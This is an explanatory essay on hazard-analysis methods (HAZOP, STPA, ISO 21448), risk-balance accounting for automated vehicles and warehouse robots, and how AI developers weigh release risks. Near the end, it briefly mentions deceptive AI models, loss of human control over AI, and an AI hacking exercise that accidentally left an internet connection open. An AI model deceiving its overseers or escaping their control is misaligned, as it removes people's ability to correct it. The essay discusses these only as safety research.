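A hypothetical hospital robot carries meals and linen along one floor. Staff open doors for it, and porters push loads between floors on trolleys. An upgrade gives the robot an arm that can open doors and a radio link to the lifts. To find the added hazards, safety engineers could use HAZOP to identify how each function could go wrong, STPA to identify how each command could be unsafe, or ISO 21448 to identify situations that the robot could not handle safely even with no faults.

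### HAZOP: guide words for each function

HAZOP, short for hazard and operability study, is common in chemical plants and similar industries. Analysts take each part of a system and combine its main properties with a fixed set of guide words. "More" and "temperature" give an overheated tank, and "reverse" and "flow" give liquid running backwards. For each combination that makes sense, the analysts record possible causes, consequences and safeguards, and recommend changes. Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, lists 11 guide words. Six of them could produce these entries for the hospital robot:

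| Guide word | Opening a door | Using a lift |
|---|---|---|
| No | The door stays shut and the robot blocks the corridor | The lift never comes and a patient's meal is late |
| More | The door swings too hard and hits someone behind it | The load is too heavy for the lift |
| Other than | The robot opens the door to the stairs and falls down them | It gets out on the wrong floor |
| As well as | A visitor follows it into a locked ward | It shares the lift with a patient and pins them to the wall |
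| Early | It drives on before the door is fully open | It drives in before the lift is level and tips over |
| Late | It closes a fire door too late to hold back smoke | It leaves as the doors close and jams them |

The old robot could not fall down the stairs because it could not open the door to them. The new robot can open the door, so analysts have to reassess old functions such as driving, which it now does in new places.

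Guiochet tested a version of HAZOP on a robotic walker that helps patients stand up. The analyst considered about 1,000 deviations and identified 16 hazards, only six of which a simpler workshop analysis had found. One of the new hazards was that the walker could get in the way of medical staff during an emergency. The work took less than half a month of one person's time. The comparison suggests that a systematic search is worth the effort, although Guiochet helped develop this version and nobody knows how many hazards both analyses missed.

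HAZOP works less well when harm depends on several functions at once or on the surroundings. Guiochet notes that HAZOP tables don't record conditions such as poor light, which can change both a deviation and its consequences. The results also depend on what the analysts count as normal. *EHAZOP* (2024), a version for assistive robots, defines deviations by what the user expects. This is useful in a hospital, where a visitor may expect the robot to wait at a closed door.

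### STPA: commands and feedback

Some accidents happen even though every part works. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft extended its legs, its sensors falsely signalled touchdown, and the software shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground. Engineers had expected the false signal, but the software's requirements did not mention it.

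STPA, or System-Theoretic Process Analysis, looks for accidents of this kind in four steps:

1. List the losses to prevent, such as an injury, and the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of which people and machines give commands to which others, and what feedback they get.
3. For each command, ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early, too late or out of order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
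4. Work out how each dangerous case could come about, including cases where someone gives the right command and nothing carries it out.

*Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) analyzes the automatic doors of a train. Keeping the doors shut is harmless at an ordinary stop but dangerous in an evacuation. Closing them is dangerous when someone is in the doorway. The controller might close them on someone because it wrongly calculates that the doorway is clear. That error could come from a broken sensor, a delayed signal or the designers' failure to include a sensor.

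The hospital robot sends the lift a similar command, to hold its doors open. If the robot stops sending it too soon, the doors close on the robot, and if it continues too long, a resuscitation team on another floor can't get the lift. Step 4 might identify a scenario in which visitors crowd into the lift around the robot, which stops because people are close. The robot and the visitors then wait for each other to move, and the doors stay open. Nothing has broken, but the robot gets no feedback about the urgent call upstairs.

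Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found all the accident scenarios that older methods such as HAZOP found, and many more. Leveson created STPA, so independent comparisons would be more convincing. But some tests were demanding, because the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident. In those tests, only the analysts using STPA found its cause.

STPA has gaps too. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that its diagram does not normally show how close things are to each other or how fire spreads, so the analysis could miss the danger of charging the robot's battery beside a linen store. Step 4 is also hard for beginners. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal procedure for those who get stuck and a way to check for missing scenarios.

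Engineers can combine the methods. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) analysed a robot that holds patients in position for a breast X-ray. They used HAZOP-style guide words to find technical and procedural problems, and STPA to find mistakes by patients and radiographers. Many of the hazards came from bad timing or misunderstanding rather than broken parts. For example, the original design required the robot to obey the radiographer within a second, which is dangerous if the radiographer gives a command too early. The revised design makes the robot check first that the patient is ready. The study can't show which method is better, because the researchers applied each to different problems.

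### ISO 21448: situations that a working machine can't handle

Engineers who use ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), look for limits in a system's abilities and for the conditions that would expose them. The standard covers road vehicles, but the maker of a hospital robot could use the same method.

The engineers might start with something the robot has to perceive, such as whether a doorway is clear, and then ask what could make it misjudge this. Suppose its sensors can't detect very thin objects, and a patient is standing on one side of a doorway with a drip stand on the other and the tube stretched between them. The robot detects two objects with a gap, drives through and pulls out the drip. HAZOP might produce the entry "robot drives through an obstructed doorway", but the ISO search identifies which obstruction the robot would fail to detect, and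 so what to test.

ISO includes misuse that designers could reasonably foresee, such as a nurse using the robot to hold a lift, and mistakes by remote helpers. It leaves out faults, cyberattacks and deliberate abuse, so a separate security analysis would have to cover a thief who hacks the robot to open the pharmacy. The method's main weakness is that it misses situations people neither think of nor meet in testing. Trials in several hospitals would help, since an engineer who has never seen a drip line across a doorway may not imagine one.

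### What the upgrade changes

All three methods look for harm that the upgraded robot could cause, so they don't list the hazards it removes. To find those, the analysts have to study the old arrangement just as carefully, including what porters do when nobody is checking. A partial list might look like this:

| Change | Hazard |
|---|---|
| Removed | Staff wedge fire doors open so that the robot can get through |
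| Reduced | Porters strain their backs pushing trolleys between floors, though some loads still need a porter |
| Added | The robot hits someone with a door, falls down the stairs, pulls out a drip or holds up a lift in an emergency |
| Moved | Collisions with the robot, once limited to one floor, now threaten patients and visitors throughout the building |
| Moved | Injuries from handling heavy loads shift from porters to the technicians who free stuck robots |

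The list already suggests some cheap improvements, such as locking the stair doors so that the robot can't open them and giving emergency staff priority in the lifts. Whether the upgrade is worthwhile depends on how often each harm happens and how bad it is, which the list doesn't show.

### Why developers of general AI models start with abilities

The delivery robot has only a few functions, but people may use the same general AI model to write software, answer medical questions and run a robot. Nobody can apply guide words to every use, so developers usually begin by testing for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon or breaking into computers. If a model clearly lacks such an ability, the developer can rule out a class of harm without knowing who will use the model or for what. Starting with the abilities that could cause a catastrophe also makes sense when time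 for testing is short.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by Feakins, Habli and Morgan, argues that this approach leaves out much of ordinary hazard analysis. The paper is about safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In other industries, engineers first define the system and its setting. They then identify hazards, remove or reduce them, decide what remaining risk is acceptable, and keep a record of this work until the system is retired. In AI safety cases, Feakins, Habli and Morgan say, developers mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no serious problem. Aircraft safety depends on decisions made throughout the design process as well as on testing.

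The researchers also object to considering only catastrophes, for which one influential framework sets a threshold of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether a model that pursues the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it does that much damage. Such a threshold would let a developer leave out smaller harms that affect many people, such as the psychological effects of a model that flatters its users.

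The accidental internet connection in Anthropic's hacking exercises supports the criticism. Anyone doing an STPA of the exercises would have asked what feedback would tell the staff that the connection was open. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies STPA beyond physical machines, to the risk that people lose control of AI. However, the worked example in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* starts with two hazards that AI researchers had already named, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction. It therefore doesn't show that an ordinary search would find hazards those researchers had missed.

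It makes sense for the developer to test the model's abilities and for each company that uses the model to analyse its own setting. A company whose agent moves customer records between databases can draw the diagram that STPA needs, and may discover that stopping the agent halfway would lose records. But the company also needs to know how the model tends to fail. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) say in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which developers don't currently provide.

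### How AI help can narrow the search

Engineers increasingly use AI for hazard analysis. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), for example, describes a tool that uses a language model in STPA. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that when an AI drafts the list of hazards and an engineer checks it, they can find fewer hazards than the engineer would alone, because the draft affects what the engineer looks for.

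With one engineer, Siddique's formula can be written as:

share of hazards found = a + (1 − a) × r × h

Here a is the share that the AI finds, h is the share that the engineer would find alone, and r is how much of that ability the engineer still has after reading the draft. Siddique breaks r down into four factors and gives each an illustrative value:

- The draft limits the kinds of hazard the engineer considers (0.8).
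- The engineer spends most of the time checking the draft and only 30% looking for what it missed (0.3).
- The engineer drops some findings because the AI did not list them (0.7).
- Managers shorten the schedule because the draft took only minutes (0.6).

Multiplied together, these leave the engineer with about a tenth of the usual ability. If the AI finds 65% of hazards and the engineer would find 85% alone, together they find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85, or 68%. Siddique compares this with other arrangements:

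| Arrangement | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| One engineer alone | 85% |
| AI drafts, one engineer checks | 68% |
| Engineer does the analysis, AI only helps with paperwork | 84% |
| Engineer drafts, AI looks for gaps | 90% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |

Some of these comparisons involve unequal staff or time. The 88% figure involves three engineers and the 68% figure only one. By Siddique's formulas, one engineer and an AI working separately would find 84%, and three engineers checking an AI draft would find 73%. With equal staff, working separately would therefore still find about 15 percentage points more. The 90% figure assumes that the engineer has the usual amount of time, while the AI-first figure assumes a shorter schedule. Without the shorter schedule, the AI-first figure would rise only to 70%.

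Siddique chose the values to be plausible and did not measure them. With the same 65% and 85%, AI drafting does harm only if the engineer retains less than about two-thirds of their usual ability. The real fraction could be higher or lower. The formula also assumes that the engineer keeps every real hazard the AI finds, and it leaves out the time wasted on false ones.

The AI's ability also matters. At Siddique's values, the AI-first arrangement reaches break-even when the AI finds about 84% of hazards by itself (the paper prints 74%, which doesn't match its formula). In tests that Siddique cites, only 19% to 37% of the HAZOP scenarios from four language models were valid, and experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 listed for STPA. Today's models are far stronger and may do much better than 65%. But someone still has to tell even an excellent model that the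 resuscitation team depends on the east lift.

The easiest precaution is for engineers to write their own list of hazards before they see the AI's. Barrett and colleagues add that an AI-written safety document can look coherent even when nobody responsible for the decision understands it. They propose that decision-makers show they can explain the argument, predict what would happen if conditions changed, and state what they don't understand. They have not yet tried the tests they devised for this.

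### What people discover after release

Every search will miss some hazards, so companies need a way to find them once the system is in use. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025) includes sections on monitoring vehicles in the field, managing changes, and handling crashes and incidents. A hospital could likewise record each time the robot stops suddenly, blocks a lift or needs rescuing.

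A hospital can learn of a hazard early from near misses, but only if staff report them. Suppose one dangerous event in 100 injures someone and the rest are near misses. If staff report only one near miss in ten, the hospital still has about a 91% chance of getting a report before the first injury. If they report one in 100, the chance falls to about 50%. A hospital that blames staff for near misses may therefore lose much of this early warning.

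Siddique notes that companies often keep incident databases private because of legal liability and trade secrets, so each company may have to discover the same hazard for itself. Mandatory reporting, like that required by the federal rules for driverless cars, partly solves this. But companies can file false reports, as Cruise did, so a regulator may also need evidence from other sources.

Independent investigators can also ask questions that the company didn't think of or would rather avoid. Investigators found the blind spot under the raised forks of the driverless forklift in Washington State, and the remote worker's mistake that led to a Waymo's school-bus violation in Austin. A count of deaths or traffic violations would not have revealed either cause.

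After an incident, engineers should look for the same weakness elsewhere. If visitors crowding round the hospital robot can trap it in a lift, they might also trap it in a fire door. A fix that covers only lifts would leave that hazard in place.

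## Adding up the gains and losses

A hospital deciding whether to buy the robot with the arm has to compare, on a single scale, fewer back strains among porters with a small chance of a blocked lift in an emergency. For driverless cars, regulators and manufacturers look for a positive risk balance, which is a recent idea.

### From a German ethics rule to an ISO example

In 2016 Germany's transport minister appointed a panel of lawyers, engineers, philosophers and car executives, led by a former constitutional judge, Udo Di Fabio. The panel, called the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), wrote 20 rules. The second allows governments to license automated driving only if it is expected to cause less harm than human driving, which the rule calls "a positive balance of risks". Under the third, if that balance is fundamentally positive, unavoidable remaining risks are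 no reason to keep the cars off the road. The German cabinet then adopted a plan to implement the results, according to Traffic Technology Today.

The commission thought that programming cars to minimise the number of victims could be justified if this lowered every road user's risk equally, not just the total. It compared such programming to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest beforehand because nobody knows who will be harmed. The comparison fails if everyone can see in advance that passengers will gain and pedestrians will lose.

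Two years later, eleven companies, including BMW, Volkswagen and Intel, took up the idea in *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019). *Safety First* makes a positive risk balance the overall goal and uses the average human driver as the baseline. It also counts the moments just before and after a person takes over from the car, which a manufacturer might be tempted to leave out. But it allows a car to do slightly worse than people in rare situations if the total stays positive, which is looser than the commission's condition.

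ISO reused parts of the companies' text in a technical report, *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems* (2020). The report set two aims, a positive risk balance and the avoidance of unreasonable risk. It also distinguished lagging measures, such as crash statistics, from leading measures, which are available before release, such as a check that the controls follow design guidelines. The commission wanted a promising balance before licensing, when a manufacturer has only leading measures.

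In 2025 ISO replaced that report with a specification that contains requirements. Manufacturers must now define criteria for the risk they will accept, and a "quantitative risk balance" is one of five example solutions. Eight years earlier, a positive balance had been a condition of licensing. A company can now set itself a stricter test or avoid publishing a balance at all.

### A procedure borrowed from drug assessment

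Drug regulators also have to approve products before anyone has seen their rare side effects. Engineers at BMW searched other industries for a way to show a positive risk balance and settled on PrOACT-URL, a procedure from European drug assessment. They rejected some alternatives because these put a price on accidents. The letters stand for eight steps:

| Step | Question about an automated car |
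|---|---|
| Problem | What will the system do, on which roads, and which crashes could it affect? |
| Objectives | What would count as safer than human driving? |
| Alternatives | What would happen without the system? |
| Consequences | Where does it do better than people, and where worse? |
| Trade-offs | Do the good effects outweigh the bad ones? |
| Uncertainty | How reliable is each figure, and could errors change the answer? |
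| Risk tolerance | How much remaining risk will the regulator accept? |
| Linked decisions | Does approval fit earlier decisions, and what precedent does it set? |

The manufacturer does the first six steps and the regulator does the last two. The engineers added a feedback loop in which the manufacturer monitors the cars after release and revises the account if they do worse than expected.

The baseline has to include crashes at speeds the system will never reach, because a system that never drives faster than 130 km/h also prevents crashes at 180 km/h. The safety target is also hard to set. On German motorways, cars covered between 591 million and 782 million kilometres per fatal crash, depending on the year, so a company that started work in a bad year would set itself an easier target. The engineers proposed averaging five years and setting the target two standard deviations above the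 average, with a further safety factor for poor data.

For the consequences, a manufacturer has no crash record to consult before release, so it relies on simulation. It runs thousands of versions of a situation, first with a model of a human driver and then with the automated system, and compares how often they crash. Longer simulations of ordinary traffic show how often each situation arises. For each kind of crash:

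new crash rate ÷ old crash rate = change in how often the situation arises × change in crash risk each time

The results then go into a total, weighted by how common each kind of crash is in national statistics.

In one demonstration, a hypothetical motorway system made a crash 57% less likely when another car cut in. But the system also kept a larger gap ahead, and more drivers cut in. If cut-ins became 20% more common, the rate of these crashes would be 1.2 × 0.43, or about 0.52, times the old rate, a reduction of 48% rather than 57%.

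The demonstration predicted 32% fewer crashes overall, but the automated system also added a hazard. If the driver ignored a request to take over, the system braked to a standstill in its lane, which made crashes more likely. Human drivers don't normally do this, so the manufacturer can't use national statistics to estimate how often it would happen and needs data on the system itself. The whole prediction also depends on the model of the human driver. If the model drives worse than real people, the prediction will overstate the system's safety benefit.

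### Risks created by reducing other risks

Braking to a standstill is meant to reduce one risk, but it creates another. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener analysed such cases in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), a book about health and environmental policy. They used "target risk" for the danger a measure is meant to reduce and "countervailing risk" for any danger it creates. They then asked whether the two risks are of the same kind and whether they fall on the same people.

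| | Same people | Different people |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of harm | Risk offset: robots hit the workers whom forklifts used to hit | Risk transfer: robots hit technicians instead |
| Different kind of harm | Risk substitution: workers avoid forklifts but strain their wrists | Risk transformation: dock workers avoid forklifts, and pickers strain their wrists |

Their "risk transfer" has a narrower meaning than usual because it covers only harm of the same kind. The table is useful because each cell requires different information. Judging an offset requires only counting, since one collision can be compared directly with another. Judging a substitution requires deciding how bad a strain is compared with a collision. When the harm moves to different people, someone also has to decide whether the shift is fair.

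Graham and Wiener recommended looking for "risk-superior" options, which reduce both risks at once, rather than living with the original danger. An example is a robot that carries shelves and also holds them at waist height.

The legal scholars Samuel Rascoff and Richard Revesz objected in 2002 that analysts of this kind look harder for bad side effects than for good ones. For example, taking forklifts out of a warehouse may also make it quieter and remove exhaust fumes, and an analysis that counts strained wrists should count those benefits too.

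### A warehouse account

Suppose a company replaces its forklifts with robots that bring shelves to workers at fixed stations. Vehicles hit fewer people, but faster and more repetitive work causes more strains, as at Amazon. The robots sometimes bump into people. Very rarely, a shared software fault makes the whole fleet fail at once, for example by blocking the exits during a fire. All the figures are invented and are per million hours of work:

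| Hazard | Events before | Events after | Weight per event | Harm before | Harm after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle strikes | 4 | 1 | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| Strains | 20 | 34 | 3 | 60 | 102 |
| Robot contacts | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Fleet failures | 0 | 0.02 | 2,000 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 24 | 38.02 | | 260 | 207 |

Harm falls by 20% even though the number of events rises by 58%, because each vehicle strike the robots prevent counts as much as nearly 17 strains.

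They win by 53 units, a margin that small changes in the inputs could erase. Each extra 0.01 fleet failures per million hours cuts the margin by 20 units, so the verdict reverses if the rate is above 0.02 + 53/2,000, or about 0.047. Each extra point on the weight of a strain cuts it by 14 units, because there are 14 more strains than before, so the verdict also reverses if a strain counts for more than 3 + 53/14, or about 6.8.

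The company can check the number of strains within a year or so, but not the rate of fleet failures. With 5,000 staff each working 2,000 hours a year, it would expect one failure every five years at the assumed rate and about one every two years at the break-even rate. It would need more than six years without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate was below break-even.

### Choosing the weights

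Weights are easier to discuss in a meaningful unit, such as a week of healthy life. If a typical strain makes life 20% worse for 15 weeks, its weight is 3. Suppose one vehicle strike in 50 kills somebody with 40 years (about 2,000 weeks) left to live, and the victim of each other strike loses 10 weeks. The average strike then has a weight of about 50. A fleet failure with a weight of 2,000 does as much harm as one such death.

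This also makes the break-even weight easier to judge. A strain that makes each week 20% worse would reach the break-even weight of 6.8 if it lasted 34 weeks instead of 15. A physiotherapist or the workers could say which duration is closer to the truth, whereas few people have an opinion about whether a strain is "worth" 3 or 7.

Compensation costs and days off work are convenient alternatives, but neither measures pain, and costs also give less weight to the same injury if the worker is low-paid. Measuring in weeks of healthy life avoids both problems, but someone still has to judge how much worse a bad wrist makes a week, and people who have had one may answer differently from people imagining it.

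Whatever the method, the company should set the weights before it sees the injury figures, and people from the stations should help choose them along with the managers. Otherwise the company could too easily justify giving a strain a weight of 5 after learning that a weight of 7 would lead it to reject the project. Publishing the break-even weights also helps, because readers who disagree about a weight can see whether their disagreement would change the result.

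### Showing a range

A single total of 207 looks much more certain than it is. Suppose the weight of a strain could be half or double the assumed value, and the rate of fleet failures four times lower or higher. The table shows the change in harm per million hours, so negative numbers favour the robots:

| Fleet failures per million hours | Strain weighs 1.5 | Strain weighs 3 | Strain weighs 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
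| 0.005 | −104 | −83 | −41 |
| 0.02 | −74 | −53 | −11 |
| 0.08 | +46 | +67 | +109 |

Within these ranges, the conclusion about net safety depends on the rate of fleet failures and not on the weight given to a strain injury. The company would therefore learn more from testing its control software than from another study of wrist strains.

Using only the middle failure rate in the table also overstates the robots' benefit. If the three rates are equally likely, their average is 0.035, not 0.02, because the high value is further from the middle than the low one. The expected saving is then 23 units instead of 53. Estimates of rare events are often skewed like this, so using only the best guess for each rate tends to understate the expected rate.

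### Who gains and who loses

The total also hides who gets hurt. Here is one way that the 260 and 207 units could divide among the staff:

| Group | Harm before | Harm after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock workers | 165 | 72 | −93 |
| Pickers at the stations | 92 | 106 | +14 |
| Technicians | 3 | 29 | +26 |
| Total | 260 | 207 | −53 |

Dock workers get the whole benefit, and the other two groups are worse off. This would fail the German commission's condition that risk should fall equally for everyone. Koopman and Widen disagree with their critics about whether that makes the robots unacceptable, but the company can't address the question if it reports only the last row.

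A group's harm also has to be compared with the hours it works. The technicians' total harm rises almost tenfold, partly because the company needs more technicians. If their share of the work goes from 2% to 10%, a technician's risk per hour roughly doubles. That is still a good reason to improve their training, but it is far less alarming than the totals in the table.

Listing the groups can also lead to a better design. If the company slowed the stations so that strains rose to 28 instead of 34, the pickers' harm would fall to 88, below where it started, and the total would fall to 189. The company would lose some of the speed it bought the robots for.

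### A separate limit on disasters

In the account, fleet failures add 40 units, the same as eight more robot contacts per million hours. Many people would not treat the two as equal, and regulators sometimes don't either. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at once should count as intolerable if its estimated chance is above one in 5,000 a year. For an accident that kills 50, that is an average of one death per century. A site that saved one life a year by preventing ordinary accidents would save far more people than that, but the limit would still apply.

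The German commission proposed a limit of this kind but gave no number. Its fourteenth rule allows automated driving only if conceivable attacks on the cars' computers would not do enough harm to permanently destroy people's trust in road transport.

Such a limit is easiest to justify when people can't learn from a smaller disaster first. A company that finds too many strains can slow the stations next month, but a fault that blocks every exit does its full damage the first time. A limit is also easier to justify when the estimated rate is little better than a guess, because any total that depends on it is then a guess too. The same is true when harm grows faster than the size of the event. For example, ten people injured in one night may each get worse care than ten injured over a year.

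The case is weaker if the old system could also cause disasters. If the forklifts ran on gas cylinders that might explode, a limit on the robots alone could keep the more dangerous system in place, so the same limit should apply to both.

A limit can also block health gains. Suppose the company allows at most 0.01 fleet failures per million hours and its engineers can't get below 0.02. If it keeps the forklifts, it gives up 53 weeks of healthy life per million hours. Its staff work 10 million hours a year, so the annual loss is 530 weeks, or about ten years, and falls mainly on dock workers. Setting the limit so low that no feasible test could show the robots meet it would amount to banning them.

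Changing the design is often the better response. The company could run half the robots on separately written software. If each version failed as often as the single one did, there would be twice as many failures, each half as large, and expected harm would stay at 40. But one fault could no longer stop the whole fleet, so some exits would probably remain clear. The company would have a reason to pay for the second version if it set a limit on the largest failure, but not if it counted only expected harm.

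### Turning the account into a decision

An account with a range from −104 to +109 supports trying robots in one warehouse before deciding whether to buy them for the rest. With 500 staff, that warehouse would provide about a million working hours in a year, enough to test the ordinary hazards while exposing a tenth of the workforce.

The company should decide in advance what would make it stop. If the other assumptions hold, the gain disappears at about 52 strains per million hours, and the forecast is 34. A rule to pause at 43 strains in the first year would have about an 8% chance of stopping a system that was performing as forecast, and about a 90% chance of stopping one that had reached 52 per million hours. Pausing at the same rate after three months would work less well, because chance affects small counts more.

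No such rule works for fleet failures, because a single building would expect only one every 50 years. The company has to watch for a warning sign instead, such as any fault that affects ten robots at once, and investigate it before adding more robots. It also needs to name someone who can order a halt without asking the manager whose bonus depends on the robots. If a halt means using forklifts again, their dangers return too, so slowing the robots or closing some aisles may be better than stopping everything.

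The account holds only while the robots' abilities, permissions and use stay the same. Suppose that a year later the company lets the robots open fire doors, and a fleet failure could now jam the doors. If that raises the weight of a fleet failure from 2,000 to 5,000, total harm rises from 207 to 267, which is more than the forklifts cause, even though the robots drive exactly as before. A new ability, a new permission, a night shift or a different kind of load should each trigger a fresh review.

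Regulators are still working out how much review ordinary software updates need. ISO's 2025 specification covers managing changes during operation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle rules, the Netherlands submitted a paper to a UN group in October 2026 describing an approach that avoids approving AI models again after each update. Requiring approval for every update would delay repairs, such as Waymo's fixes for flooded roads. But the update behind Waymo's school-bus violations added no new ability, so a company can't assume that such updates are harmless. It should at least repeat its old safety tests for every update, and keep the full review for changes in what the machine can do, is allowed to do or is asked to do.

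### What the law requires at the end of 2026

The law requires something less exact from manufacturers than a full tally of safety gains and losses. Nolte and colleagues describe two ways to make "safe enough" concrete in regulation. Lawmakers can require particular measurements and checklists, or they can define terms such as "safety" and "risk" more clearly. The new UN regulation on automated driving leaves most of the measuring to manufacturers.

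That regulation, No. 185, is not yet in force. A UN committee approved the text in June 2026, and the United Nations (2026) sent out the draft on 30 July, giving countries six months to object. It will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object. Even then, it won't bind countries that have objected or chosen not to apply it yet.

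The draft sets two safety standards. According to Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, a system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and must not create unreasonable risk for its occupants or other road users. Manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system and keep monitoring their cars after release (UN News, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) says the regulation relies more on safety management systems, safety cases and reports from cars in use than on pass-fail tests.

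Nobody has fixed how safe a competent and careful driver is. Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the driver is a general idea, and manufacturers would explain how they apply it. They may use a model driver, rules of good behaviour or both, with neither preferred. Delegates were still discussing a revised version in September 2026. Consumer Reports, the American consumer group, wants "clear, objective and measurable" criteria, according to Collision Repair Mag. Its objection is sound, because two manufacturers could define the driver differently and both pass. But a single official crash rate would be hard to set for every country, road and type of vehicle.

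An EU regulation already in force requires manufacturers to document that a fully automated system is free of unreasonable safety risks in relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime, according to the text on EUR-Lex. The United States has not joined the agreement behind the UN regulation, but it helped write a parallel text and said in January that it would publish that text for comment.

Britain comes closest to asking for a total of the safety gains and losses. Its Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. A fleet could meet the first aim but not the second if, for instance, cheap rides drew people off trains and greatly increased traffic. Neither aim requires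 every group of road users to benefit.

The Act also requires each vehicle to travel "safely", meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. So Britain combines a balance with limits, as Koopman and Widen recommend, though it leaves what counts as acceptable to judgement. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

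### Why AI risk reports seldom count benefits

Developers of AI models, by contrast, mostly report how much danger a model adds and whether their safeguards keep that danger low enough. Waymo's release process is partly similar, since Favarò and colleagues describe it as an assessment of the risk that remains. But outsiders can compare Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers, and they have no similar way to check how much harm an AI model prevents.

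There are good reasons to keep benefits out of the sum. Developers profit from release and could exaggerate its benefits, and those claims are harder to check than a failed safety test. If a developer held a system back, a competitor would provide many of the same benefits a few months later. If the danger is a catastrophe, the right rule may be a limit on risk that no benefit can offset, for the same reasons as in the warehouse.

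Developers don't consistently apply such a limit. Anthropic argued that the security benefits of releasing Mythos Preview justified the added risk, which is a claim about the balance between the two. Suppose a model's repairs prevent 20 serious break-ins a year, but the model adds a one in 10,000 yearly chance of a disaster as bad as 100,000 break-ins. The expected harm is equal to 10 break-ins a year, so the release does more good than harm. If the chance is one in 2,000, the expected harm rises to 50 and outweighs the benefit. A careful developer might describe either chance as "very low", so that description isn't enough to tell whether a release is beneficial overall.

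Judging each release only by the risk it adds can also hide a large total increase. If each new model is 10% riskier than the last, the risk after ten releases is 2.6 times as high as it was at the start. Car regulators avoid this problem by comparing every new car model with a human driver. An AI developer could similarly compare each new model with both the previous one and a fixed baseline, such as the models available in a particular year.

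Developers could also borrow the "alternatives" step from drug assessment and compare a general release, a limited release and no release. Anthropic chose between such options in April. It could show its reasoning without claiming to know the chance of a disaster. For each of several assumed chances, it could publish how many serious break-ins the repairs would have to prevent for the release to be worthwhile. Security researchers could then say whether those numbers were realistic.
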